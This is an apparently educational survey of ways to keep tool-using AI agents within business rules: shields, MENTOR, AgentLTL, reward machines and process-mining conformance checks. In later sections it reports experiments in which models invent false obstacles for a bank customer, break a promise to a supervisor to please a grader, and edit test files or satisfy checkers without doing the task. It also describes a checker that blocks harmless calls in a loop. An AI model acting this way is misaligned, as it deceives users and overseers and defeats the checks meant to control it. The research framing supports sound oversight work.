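Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to maximize reward, which is risky if some errors do damage. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) add a shield either before or after the agent. A shield before the agent gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, while one after the agent checks the chosen action and replaces it with a safe one if it is unsafe.

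Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. An agent that opens the valve at 95 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but the tank may gain 6 litres before the valve can close again. The shield therefore forbids opening it above 93 litres. The agent can still learn the most energy-efficient way to run the heater within these limits.

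Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the safety rules and always leaves at least one action available. It also interferes as little as possible, since it blocks an action only if some behaviour allowed by the model of the environment could then force a breach. That model can be coarse, but the guarantee no longer applies if the environment does something the model excludes. In the shop, this would happen if the finance team approved a request and then withdrew its approval.

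Obligations are harder to shield than safety rules. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) notes that if a shield can enforce a safety rule at all, there is a single most permissive way to do so. Obligations generally have no most permissive shield. For example, a shield could let the agent repeat `look_up` up to five times before it must notify the customer, or six, or any other number, and each higher limit would be more permissive. A shield that allowed every number would also let the agent repeat `look_up` forever and never notify the customer.

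Corsi and colleagues also handle rules that change while the system runs. They compute one shield per safety rule in advance and allow only the actions that all the currently relevant shields allow. That can leave states with no allowed action, so the program removes those states, then any states that now lead only to them, and so on. A shop that combined separately tested rules would need to do the same, because each rule may leave a way to finish that another rule blocks.

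Building a shield for every state in advance can take a lot of computation, since the number of states grows exponentially with the number of things the model tracks. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) instead analyse only the agent's upcoming decisions, while the agent is still carrying out its previous one.

### When some risk is acceptable

The shields above treat any possible breach as unacceptable, however unlikely. If almost every action carries some risk, such a shield may block nearly everything. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare risks instead. Let r(*a*) be the lowest probability of an eventual breach that the agent can achieve after action *a*, and r\* the lowest value among all actions available now. For a chosen number δ between 0 and 1, the shield allows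 *a* if:

δ · r(*a*) ≤ r\*

Suppose the agent must file a request with one of two teams. One refuses 4% of requests and the other 10%, and a refusal leads to a breach. With δ = 0.5, the shield blocks filing with the stricter team, because 0.5 × 10% = 5%, which is more than 4%. With δ = 0.4, it allows both teams. But if the agent may also close the case without risk, the lowest available risk, r\*, is 0, and the shield blocks both teams for any δ above 0.

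This kind of shield needs probabilities, which Jansen and colleagues estimate by observing how the other agents behave. It also doesn't limit the total risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can take several actions that each pass the test and still exceed the overall limit.

They also prove that no shield can both guarantee an overall limit on breaches and never interfere with an agent that stays within it. Suppose the limit is 50%, half of all cases go to state A and half to state B, and in each state the agent can choose between a safe action and one that certainly causes a breach. An agent that takes the bad action only in A stays within the limit, as does one that takes it only in B. A shield that never interferes with either agent must allow the bad action in both states, so an agent that takes it in both will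 cause a breach in every case. The shield can't distinguish between these agents because it has information only about the current case, not about what the agent would have done in the other state.

A shop rarely knows such probabilities, and it wants no unapproved refunds at all. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that needs only the graph of possible moves. The shield forbids unsafe actions and handles obligations by raising the probability of a neglected action each time the agent passes it over.

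Their method can either allow for the worst outcome every time or assume that any possible outcome will eventually happen if the action is repeated. If refusals weren't final, the method would, under the second assumption, accept an agent that resubmitted a refused request until somebody approved it. The first assumption is the sensible one for decisions made by people.

### How MENTOR adapts shields to language agents

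An agent has practically unlimited actions because a refund call, for example, contains an amount and an account number, whereas a water valve has only two settings. Tool results may also be text, and the agent writes each call one token (a short piece of text) at a time. Researchers are extending shields to richer data. *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) does so for a four-legged robot that a language model controls. MENTOR, which Anand and colleagues released in October 2026, is the fullest attempt so far to shield agents that follow a written manual.

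Its construction begins with two language models. A translator turns the manual and the list of tools into temporal formulas and constraints on arguments. An evaluator writes test traces from the manual and labels each as compliant or not. An ordinary program compares these labels with the results of the formal rules and sends disagreements back to the translator, which can revise the rules or contest the label. A third model settles any remaining disagreements. Final agreement is evidence, but not proof, that the rules match the manual.

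The running example is a manual for business travel. The agent must check the distance before booking, may not book flights under 500 km, and may book business class only if the user has an urgent reason and no economy seat is left. MENTOR turns the temporal formulas into a game graph in which every state contains the requirements still to be met. For each state where the agent moves, it marks two kinds of call:

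- **Unsafe calls** break a rule immediately or make a later breach unavoidable.
- **Progressing calls** bring the agent closer to meeting an open obligation.

At the start of a booking task, both booking tools are unsafe and `check_distance` is progressing. Ending the task is also unsafe, because nobody has booked the trip yet. The agent may still make any other safe call, even one that doesn't bring it closer to finishing. If the manual lets the agent give up an obligation under some condition, the formula has to list that alternative, just as the shop's rule had to list `cancel_request`.

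The graph doesn't cover the arguments of tool calls, so an SMT solver checks those against the facts of the case. Without this check, errors can go unnoticed, because agents often ignore what their tools return. In SOP-Bench, a benchmark of operating procedures, agents have to look up a patient's details and pass them to a registration tool, but the scorer doesn't check those arguments. Qwen3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, passed details that didn't match the lookup in 68% of the unshielded runs that the scorer counted as successful. With MENTOR, none of the successful runs had this mismatch.

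For example, MENTOR's labeller, the language model with a fixed list of labels, marks a free-text distance result as "at least 500 km". It also turns a request for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago into a structured event with those cities and `urgent=false`.

MENTOR can deliver its decisions through a prompt shield or a token shield. The prompt shield refuses an unsafe call, quotes the relevant sentence of the manual and suggests a specific permitted call. After a permitted call, it reminds the agent of any open obligations. The token shield also changes the model's token probabilities, so it needs access to them. It sets a token's probability to zero if the token can only lead to an unsafe tool name, so it can't block the shared beginning of `book_flight` and `book_train` if one of them is safe. It also makes progressing calls more likely, and increases their probability further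 the longer the agent goes without making one. MENTOR still checks the finished call, because arguments that are each acceptable can form a forbidden combination.

### What MENTOR achieved

Anand and colleagues report Pass^5, the probability that an agent completes a task correctly in all five of its runs, averaged over the tasks. On MANTRA, their own benchmark, the prompt shield had these results with two small commercial models:

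| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini alone | GPT-5.4 mini with MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | Claude Haiku 4.5 with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| τ²-retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| τ²-airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

The standard errors are between 5 and 8 percentage points, so the small gain for Haiku in retail could easily be due to chance. The gains for GPT-5.4 mini in retail and airline are more convincing. Open models also improved. With the prompt shield, the small model Gemma 4 reached 72% in Operations, higher than either commercial model without a shield. On AgentOrca, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters completed 76% of banking tasks and 85% of healthcare tasks in all five runs with the prompt shield. Without a shield, it failed every task at least once.

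Anand and colleagues also compared MENTOR with three other checkers on MANTRA. AgentSpec enforces fixed rules, which in this comparison came from MENTOR's own translation loop. Progent has a language model write and update rules during the run, and DynaGuard has one judge each call. The table gives the share of single runs that succeeded, averaged over four open models:

| Checker | Operations | Sneaky Sasquatch | τ²-retail | τ²-airline |
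|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 51% | 31% | 45% |
| AgentSpec | 65% | 48% | 39% | 51% |
| Progent | 58% | 48% | 34% | 46% |
| DynaGuard | 36% | 48% | 26% | 36% |
| MENTOR, prompt shield | 76% | 72% | 48% | 65% |
| MENTOR, token shield | 69% | 70% | 49% | 63% |

In every domain, agents did worse with DynaGuard than with no checker. MENTOR did best on average, though AgentSpec scored higher in Operations with Qwen3.6, the strongest of the four models (84% against 79%).

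The choice of labeller mattered greatly in the Sneaky Sasquatch domain but made little difference in τ²-retail. In Sneaky Sasquatch, Qwen3 completed 80% of tasks three times out of three when GPT-4.1 supplied the labels. When open models that had not been trained for labelling supplied them, the figure fell to between 2% and 7%. Without a shield, Qwen3 completed 33% of these tasks five times out of five, which is a harder test, so a shield with bad labels was far worse than none. With a small open model that the researchers trained on GPT-4.1's labels, the figure was 68%.

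The translation also needs a strong model. When Claude Opus 5 wrote the rules, Gemma 4 succeeded in all three runs on 75% of Operations tasks, compared with 55% when Qwen3.8 wrote them.

The translation may be wrong, especially where the manual is ambiguous, and the token shield needs a new implementation for each model's tool-call format. MENTOR checks only tool calls, so the researchers don't consider it suitable for work that involves conversation with people. Their retail and airline tasks are adapted from τ²-bench but leave out the simulated customer, which makes them easier to shield than the shop's cases.

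The obligations aren't fully enforced either. On MANTRA, MENTOR lets the agent finish with obligations still open after 25 calls. Without some limit, an agent that never did the missing step could run forever. A company could instead pass the case to an employee at that limit.

### Why a refusal needs advice

Checkers that only refuse calls often leave agents repeating the same ones. In one airline task, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because its judge wrongly treated every action as needing the user's confirmation. The agent, Gemma 4, cycled through the same three calls until it ran out of steps. The judge's input included only calls that had gone through, so it had no record of the ones it had already blocked.

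A correct refusal can have the same effect. In a task where the user wanted business class without an urgent reason, AgentSpec blocked that booking in 13 of 20 runs but didn't tell the agent that economy was allowed. Five runs ended without any flight, probably because a model chooses its next call from the conversation so far, and a bare refusal adds little to suggest a different call. Agents sometimes work out the missing step on their own, as most did after the sequence guard blocked them in the outage scenario, but weaker models seem to need more help.

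The weakest model, Llama 3.1, couldn't always use the prompt shield's advice. In one task, it had to check the food inventory before giving a patient milk for a magnesium deficiency. The prompt shield blocked the milk and named the missing call, but Llama repeated the blocked call and never checked the inventory. The token shield prevented Llama from writing the forbidden call, so it checked the inventory, found cheese and treated the patient. Across the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks, Llama's Pass^5 was 9% with the prompt shield and 42% with the token shield. Qwen3, which could follow the advice, did worse with the token shield, scoring 37% compared with 77% with the prompt shield.

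These traces make a good case for advice, but the experiments don't isolate its effect. MENTOR also has a better labeller than AgentSpec, which relies on keywords, and no ablation removes the advice.

Advice can also steer an agent towards a permitted action that nobody wants. If the shop's agent tries to pay €140 without approval, a solver looking for a permitted amount could suggest €100. The agent would then pay a partial refund the customer hadn't asked for, much like the unrequested $500 refunds in Stettler and colleagues' experiment. The shop could prevent this by adding a constraint that the refund must equal the amount owed, so that the only useful advice is to request approval.

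### An exit the agent can talk about

A permitted way to finish must also give the agent something truthful to tell the customer. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) tested GPT-4o, an older model, as a bank's customer-service agent. A second model played an increasingly frustrated user, and a state machine blocked what that user wanted. They then removed the agent's honest ways out, such as admitting to being an AI or referring to bank policy, one after another.

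The agent invented no technical obstacles in 360 turns while it still had honest ways out, although it often revealed data it should have withheld. After the researchers removed the data and forbade it to drop its role, it told the user that a slow "hand-off" between two systems was delaying the bill, though no such hand-off appeared in its instructions. When it had no honest way out, it invented obstacles in 29 of 60 turns in one test.

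These rates don't apply to ordinary deployments, because the conditions were extreme and the harshest prompts included examples of fabrication. However, Rodríguez and colleagues had already hinted at such excuses to the agent in some of the conversations where it fabricated nothing. The lack of a permitted way to finish therefore seems to have mattered more than the hints.

`cancel_request` therefore solves only half of the shop's problem. The agent should also be free to tell the customer that the finance team refused the refund, and the shop can require a `notify` after every cancellation. The shield can ensure that the agent sends this message before closing the case, but it can't check whether the stated reason is true.

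## Reward machines: training the agent on the process

A shield controls which calls reach the shop's software, but it doesn't make the model less likely to propose an unapproved refund in the next case. Reinforcement learning can change the model itself. It needs a reward function, a program that scores what the agent does. In a business process, the right score for a step depends on the steps before it. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced reward machines to express rewards that depend on earlier steps.

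### A reward machine for refunds

A reward machine is a state machine that pays out a reward, positive or negative, each time it reads an event. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines the simple version as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩ over a set of possible events:

- U is a finite set of states, and u₀ is the one in which the machine starts.
- F is a set of terminal states, in which the run ends.
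- δᵤ(u, σ) is the next state if the machine is in state u and reads σ, the set of events that are true at that step.
- δᵣ(u, σ) is the reward for that step, a number.

In the refund process, exactly one event happens at each step, so σ is that event. The shop's state machine already has the states and transitions, with Closed and breach as terminal states, so only the rewards need to be added.

Paying 1 for every permitted trace would be a mistake. The rules allow a case to close without a refund, so the agent could earn the full reward by calling `close` as its first step. The shop therefore needs training cases with known answers. Suppose that in one of them it owes the customer €140. A refund of any other amount then leads to breach. So does a new event, `stop`, which the labelling step records if the agent ends its run without closing the case. The rewards are:

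| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| `close` in Told | +1 |
| Any event that leads to breach | −1 |
| Every other event | 0 |

The next table compares a compliant trace with one that skips `notify`:

| Step | Compliant trace | State and reward | Trace without `notify` | State and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `identify` | Identified, 0 | `identify` | Identified, 0 |
| 2 | `look_up` | Ready, 0 | `look_up` | Ready, 0 |
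| 3 | `approve` | Approved, 0 | `approve` | Approved, 0 |
| 4 | `refund_large` | Paid, 0 | `refund_large` | Paid, 0 |
| 5 | `notify` | Told, 0 | `close` | breach, −1 |
| 6 | `close` | Closed, +1 | | |
| Total | | +1 | | −1 |

An agent that stops after the payment also ends with −1, and one that closes the case without paying gets 0. For cases where the shop owes nothing, a second machine would give +1 for closing without a refund and −1 for any refund.

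### Why the learner needs the machine's state

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward for an action depends only on the current state of the environment. Suppose the learner sees only the order record, which reads "refund paid, case open" both before and after the agent notifies the customer. Calling `close` at that point earns +1 if the agent has notified the customer and −1 if it hasn't. If the agent had notified the customer in half of its past runs, the learner would estimate the value of `close` at 0 and would not learn to notify the customer first.

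The machine's state removes the ambiguity by splitting "refund paid" into two situations, one with the machine in Paid and one with it in Told. The learner can learn a separate value for `close` in each. With the machine's state included, the reward no longer depends on history, only on the present state of the environment and the machine.

Ordinary learning methods then work unchanged. Toro Icarte and colleagues also show how to learn faster by reusing each experience for every machine state. When the agent closes a case too early and gets −1, a program can calculate that the same call in the state Told would have earned +1, so the learner can use both results. They prove that this method converges to the best policy with Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values, if the learner tries every action in every situation infinitely often, but there is no such guarantee with neural networks.

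A language model receives the whole conversation as input, so in principle it could track the state itself, but reward alone may not teach it to. In a preliminary test, *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) trained a language-model agent on a task with a hidden state machine. Within the training budget, the agent learned the local task but not the machine's counter. Since the shop runs the machine anyway, it can tell the agent which state the case is in.

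### Rewards along the way

A reward that comes only at the end can be too rare to learn from. *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* (2026) notes that if an agent gets each step right with probability p, it gets all T steps right with probability p^T. At 70% per step, only about 12% of attempts at the six-step refund succeed, and the reward doesn't show how close the other 88% came.

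Partial rewards help, but they can also reinforce the wrong behavior. If the shop gave extra reward for every `look_up`, the agent could increase its total reward by looking up the order repeatedly. Potential-based reward shaping avoids this. The shop gives each state u a value Φ(u) for how far along the case is, and adds γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) to the reward for moving from u to u′. The factor γ, at most 1, discounts later rewards.

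With γ = 1, let Φ be 0 for Start, 0.1 each for Identified and Found, 0.2 for Ready, 0.4 for Approved, 0.6 for Paid, 0.8 for Told and 0 for both terminal states. The rewards on the compliant trace are now 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which still add up to 1. On the trace without `notify`, the rewards add up to 0.6 by the payment, and closing too early then gives −1 − 0.6 = −1.6, so the total is still −1. The bonuses cancel out in every finished run, and shaping of this kind doesn't change which policies are best. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the values of Φ automatically from the machine.

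### Likely and guaranteed

Unlike a shield, which blocks certain actions, training only changes how likely the agent is to take them. A language model gives every possible next token some probability, so training can make a forbidden call rare but can't rule it out. If training reduced unapproved refunds to 1 in 1,000, a shop that pays 1,000 large refunds a week would still make about one unapproved payment a week, and nobody could predict which one.

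But training can encourage the agent to meet obligations, which a gate that only refuses calls can't enforce. It can make the agent likely to send the notification, and more likely to take the permitted alternative after a refusal. A shop would therefore want both training and a gate, ideally with one set of rules for both.

### AgentLTL: one specification for the gate and the reward

AgentLTL, which Elkoussy and Perez released in July 2026, uses the same rules to score finished traces, block calls and train the agent. Its language has predicates, the usual temporal operators for finite traces, and quantifiers that apply a rule to each order or file separately. The predicates describe calls, for example that the agent called one tool before another, or called a tool exactly twice or with certain arguments.

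Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is:

C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

In their tests, Elkoussy and Perez sorted the rules into six groups:

| What the rule checks | Weight |
|---|---|
| All the required calls come in the right order | 4 |
| Two particular calls come in the right order | 3 |
| The agent calls a tool the right number of times | 3 |
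| The agent takes the right branch | 2 |
| Arguments match those given in the prompt | 1.5 |
| All arguments are exactly right, including computed ones | 1 |

The last group has a low weight because one early arithmetic mistake makes all the later values wrong, even if the agent follows the procedure perfectly.

The rules were tested as a gate on seven models. The tasks covered twelve kinds of procedure with loops, branches and lists, and took 2 to 50 calls. In one, the agent fetches a list of numbers, sends each to one of two tools depending on whether it is even or odd, and adds up the results. The gate used only rules that a trace can irreversibly break before it is finished.

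The gate had two settings. "Block-and-warn" refuses a call and explains why, but lets it through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. "Soft-block" never lets the call through and ends the run after three violations of the same rule. Each model did 360 runs per setting, with these average compliance scores:

| Model | No gate | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
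| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. The two that did slightly worse already had the highest scores without a gate. Elkoussy and Perez write that soft-block was the worst setting for four models, though their scores show this for only three. Ending a run can lower the score because the agent loses the chance to correct its mistake and complete the remaining steps. For payments, a shop would need to combine the two settings, so that the agent can't override a block by repeating the action but has more chances to continue with something else.

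Compliance and correct answers often did not occur together. Without a gate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of calls. Qwen3-Next-80B had the second-highest compliance score but gave the right answer in only 43% of runs.

### Training a small model on the score

Elkoussy and Perez then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 300 simplified tasks of three to eight calls. For each task, the model made 16 attempts, and training shifted it towards the ones that earned more. The reward was:

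R = 0.5 C + 0.25 A + 0.25 D

A is 1 for a correct answer. D measures how close the trace is to a model solution. It equals e^(−d), where d increases by 1 for each missing, extra or wrong call and by 0.5 for each call to the right tool with wrong arguments.

| Test | Correct answers, before → after | Compliance, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns not used in training | 7.7% → 46.2% | 0.628 → 0.803 |
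| Familiar patterns with new tool names | 23.1% → 61.5% | 0.647 → 0.772 |
| Full benchmark | 13.4% → 57.2% | 0.562 → 0.775 |

On the unseen patterns, accuracy rose by about 38 percentage points and compliance by 17.5. The gain with new tool names suggests that the model learned more than the order of particular tool names. On the full benchmark, it used an average of 9 calls per task, down from 50. It still got 0% of the tasks involving nested loops with branches correct.

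All the tools were synthetic and did fixed arithmetic on whole numbers. For example, `tool_c` multiplies a number by 3 and adds 1. The tests included no tool failures, customer disputes or ambiguous procedures. Elkoussy and Perez trained only one model, and each of the first two tests had only 39 tasks. The reward also combined three terms, so the compliance score's contribution can't be isolated from the results. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) is closer to office work because it uses simulated versions of Atlassian's ticket and wiki software. Its rewards include a bonus for checking a record, changing it and verifying the change.

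A weighted score also lets good results make up for a broken rule. Suppose the shop used this reward for the €140 case, with equal weights for its six rules and the right payment as the answer:

| Trace | C | A | D | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant refund | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Refund without approval | 0.83 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| `identify`, `look_up`, `close` | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.51 |

Under the weighted score, an unapproved refund earns 50% more than closing the case without paying. The reward machine instead gives the unapproved refund −1 and closing without paying 0. An agent that has trouble getting approvals during training could learn from the weighted score that paying without approval is the next best option. To prevent this, the shop could give the approval rule a much higher weight, or set the whole reward to zero if the agent breaks it.

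### Reward machines written by language models

Writing a reward machine by hand takes expertise, so researchers have had language models do it. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to turn a task description into a machine, the code that detects its events, and a short description of each state. A second model criticized the drafts, and a person could correct them. With the resulting rewards, a learner solved three long grid-world puzzles on which all the other methods made no progress. In a Minecraft-like world, another learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond. A single learner handling up to ten tasks did well only if it received both the rewards and the description of its current state.

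ARM-FM's event detectors read the simulator's internal data. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) replaced them with a model that labels events from images. Its language model wrote a reward machine equivalent to an expert's in 114 of 120 attempts, and the other six were malformed. Labelling events was harder. In a task where a robot had to close and lock a drawer and a window, the learner succeeded 53% of the time with the image model's labels and 97% with the true ones.

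Parac and Ardon reduce the damage by tracking a probability for each machine state. Without these probabilities, the robot succeeded only 16% of the time. A shop could train an agent on a machine that gives a 90% probability that a refund has approval, but it shouldn't pay a real refund on that basis.

Both groups tested their methods in grid worlds, 3D games and robot simulations, and neither tried a business process. Parac and Ardon used the experts' machines when they trained their agents, so their success rates don't reflect errors in the generated machines. A description such as "pick up the red box, then the green box" is also much harder to misread than a refund manual.

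### Learning to satisfy the checker

An agent trained on a checker's score may learn to satisfy the checker without fulfilling the purpose of the rules. The shop's agent could earn the full reward even if it met the notification rule with a message that reads "Your case has been updated", or worded its approval requests so that employees agree without looking into the claim.

An agent can satisfy a rule without doing the task, even when it hasn't been trained on the rule. Elkoussy and Perez tested their rule that details cited in an answer must appear in earlier tool results. A stricter prompt raised the share of answers that passed, but for the larger models most of the additional passes were refusals, which pass because they cite nothing. Training can make this problem worse. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) rewarded a model for making required tool calls while it worked on images,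 and the model learned to collect rewards in ways its developers hadn't intended.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model follow its grader, the automated process that scores its work. Such a model behaves like one that follows its developers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers created a conflict. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as memos and articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

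Both copies then had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, in a coding task that they could finish only by using it. The models came from an early and a late stage of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
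| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In one late run, the model recalled that the leadership would treat a broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, which would fail if it kept its word. It promised not to use the tool, then used it. This evidence comes from one training run and fairly short programming tasks, so it doesn't show how strong the effect would be in an agent trained on refund rules.

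Rewarding the process might help, since much of the trouble seems to come from rewarding results alone. Højmark and colleagues also measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to edit its own test files, in training that rewarded any accepted solution regardless of how the model reached it. On short Python tasks, the grader's supposed preferences shifted this version's coding style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. A reward that also checked the steps would have penalized editing the tests, but the program that checks the steps is itself a grader, and a model can learn to please it in the same way.

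More varied training cases may not solve the problem either. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets as much reward as one that shares the developers' aims, so training does not favor the second. The AgentLTL results on unseen patterns are equally consistent with a model that learned to follow procedures and one that learned what the score rewards. "Inoculation prompting", which narrows the gap between what developers ask for in training and what they reward, helps only partly.

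A gate works better when the rule concerns a specific call. The promise in the experiment was about one named tool, and a gate could have blocked that tool whatever the model's reasons for using it. But a gate can't tell a useful notification from an empty one, and if the shop trains the agent on the gate's own rules, the agent may learn exactly what the gate doesn't check. Elkoussy and Perez use one specification for training, testing and deployment, which has the advantage of keeping the three consistent. The shop can keep that shared specification and still have employees read a sample of notifications and approval requests, as long as it never uses their verdicts as a reward.

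## Process mining: comparing recorded behaviour with a model

Employees have time to read only a sample of the agent's cases, but a program can go through all of them. Process mining works on an event log, a finite collection of traces in which the same trace may occur many times. A shop's log might hold 700 cases with one sequence of events, 200 with another and a few dozen with unusual sequences.

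*Evaluating Conformance Measures in Process Mining using Conformance Propositions* (Syring, Tax and van der Aalst, 2019) distinguishes two uses of such a log. Conformance checking measures how closely the log agrees with an existing model of the process. In process discovery, an algorithm produces a model from the log alone, for instance a Petri net or a state machine.

*A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes three main ways to check conformance. Rule-based checking counts the rules that each trace breaks. AgentLTL's compliance score works this way, and Elkoussy and Perez present their framework as an adaptation of conformance checking to agents. Token replay runs the trace through a Petri net and counts the tokens that are missing when a step needs them or left over at the end. Alignment, the current standard, looks for the permitted trace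 closest to what happened.

### Aligning a trace with a model

Suppose the shop owes a customer €20, and its model for such cases is the single sequence `identify`, `look_up`, `refund`, `notify`, `close`. The agent's trace is `identify`, `refund`, `close`. An alignment goes through the trace and the model side by side, using three kinds of move:

- **Synchronous move**: trace and model advance together on the same event. This costs 0.
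- **Model move**: only the model advances, because the agent skipped a step. This costs 1.
- **Log move**: only the trace advances, because the agent did something the model has no place for. This also costs 1.

| Trace | Model | Move | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| `identify` | `identify` | synchronous | 0 |
| – | `look_up` | model | 1 |
| `refund` | `refund` | synchronous | 0 |
| – | `notify` | model | 1 |
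| `close` | `close` | synchronous | 0 |

The total cost is 2, and no other alignment has a lower one. To get a score between 0 and 1, the program divides this cost by the worst-case cost, in which nothing matches. Here the worst case is 3 log moves for the trace plus 5 model moves for the model, a cost of 8. The trace's fitness is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

The diagnosis depends on the model. The shop's full state machine also lets the agent close a case without paying, so `identify`, `close` is a permitted trace. The optimal alignment with that machine has a single log move, which treats the refund as surplus. The shortest permitted trace is `close` alone, so the worst case is 3 + 1 = 4, and the fitness is again 0.75. But this report lists a refund that should not have happened, whereas the first listed two missing steps. Which description is right depends on whether the shop owed the money, which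 the trace doesn't show.

A case can have several optimal alignments even with a single model. Grohs, Pfeiffer and Rehse (2025), in *Proactive conformance checking*, describe a loan case in which approval and registration happened in the wrong order. One optimal alignment moves the approval and another moves the registration. To get consistent results, they computed the alignments for each log 100 times and kept the set with the fewest distinct deviations.

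Alignments can also be slow to compute. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (Schwanen and van der Aalst, 2026) proves that computing them is PSPACE-complete for Petri nets that never hold more than one token in a place, so in the worst case every known method takes exponential time. Parallel branches contribute to the difficulty. The time grows only polynomially if each transition has one input place and one output place and the net holds a single token, as in the shop's state machine.

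### What the fitness score hides

Two more traces of the €20 case each have one step missing. The agent skips `notify` in one and `identify` in the other. Both traces have a cost of 1 and a worst case of 4 + 5 = 9, so both have a fitness of 0.89, even though skipping `notify` may leave the customer wondering where the money came from and skipping `identify` may mean the shop paid a stranger.

A breach lowers fitness even less when the process is long. If the model has 20 steps and the agent skips only the approval, the fitness is 1 − 1/39 = 0.97. Averaging over the log reduces the effect again. In a log of 1,000 cases where 10 lack identification and the rest are perfect, the average fitness is 0.999.

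One remedy is to give moves different costs, since some omissions do far more damage than others. Suppose a missing `identify` has a cost of 10. The worst-case cost for each of the two traces is now 4 + 14 = 18. The score for the trace without identification drops to 1 − 10/18 = 0.44, while the score for the one without notification rises to 1 − 1/18 = 0.94.

With the full state machine, this change alone would achieve nothing, because the program would treat the refund as a surplus event, with a penalty of 1, to avoid the higher penalty for the model move. The shop would also have to raise the penalty for a surplus refund. For rules that nobody may break, it is simpler to report a count, such as "10 refunds without identification", and use fitness only to find generally disorderly cases.

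### Precision and generalisation

Fitness measures whether the model permits what happened. It doesn't measure how much else the model permits. Precision does, by asking how much of the permitted behaviour occurs in the log. In their simplest form, with L for the set of different traces in the log and M for the set of traces the model permits, the two measures are:

fitness = |L ∩ M| / |L|  precision = |L ∩ M| / |M|

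Recall the Petri net for large refunds, which permits the three checks in any of six orders. Suppose the log contains only two of these orders:

| Model | Traces it permits | Fitness | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of the two recorded traces | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The Petri net | 6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Any event at any time | infinitely many | 1 | undefined |

The last model, known as a "flower model", has perfect fitness for every possible log. A gate built from it would never block a call, so high fitness alone is no evidence that a model constrains anything.

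Other precision measures can also score models with infinitely many traces. *Precision and Fitness in Object-Centric Process Mining* (2021) applies one to logs in which an event can belong to several objects, such as an order and its items. A flower model had a precision of 0.25 and a more suitable model 0.57, although both had perfect fitness. Such scores should be interpreted with care, because *The Imprecisions of Precision Measures in Process Mining* (2017) found that no measure then available consistently met its basic requirements for measuring precision.

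The list of recorded traces scores best in the table, but it would make a poor gate. If the agent did the checks in a third, unrecorded order, the gate would refuse a valid refund. The model lacks generalisation, which means permitting proper behaviour that the log doesn't yet contain. Syring and colleagues note that researchers haven't agreed on how to define generalisation, which is understandable because it concerns cases that nobody has recorded.

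### Checking afterwards, during the case or in advance

What a comparison can prevent depends on when it runs. Suppose an agent is going to pay a refund and close the case without notifying the customer:

| Time of the check | What the shop can still do |
|---|---|
| After the case has closed | Write to the customer late, and correct the agent or the rules before the next case |
| During the case, before each call | Refuse `close` until the agent has sent the notification |
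| Before any breach is in sight | Remind the agent, or have an employee follow the case |

Grohs and colleagues developed a method for the third row. They aligned past traces with a model of the process, then labelled the partial trace up to each event with the deviations still to come. They trained a separate neural network to predict each type of deviation. The networks' inputs included the steps so far, who had carried them out, and details such as the size of a loan.

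They work from an explicit process model because how often a step occurs doesn't establish whether it is a deviation. Most deviations in their logs were rare, though, so a network could have scored well by never predicting any. They therefore removed many conforming examples from the training data and gave the deviating ones 16 times as much weight.

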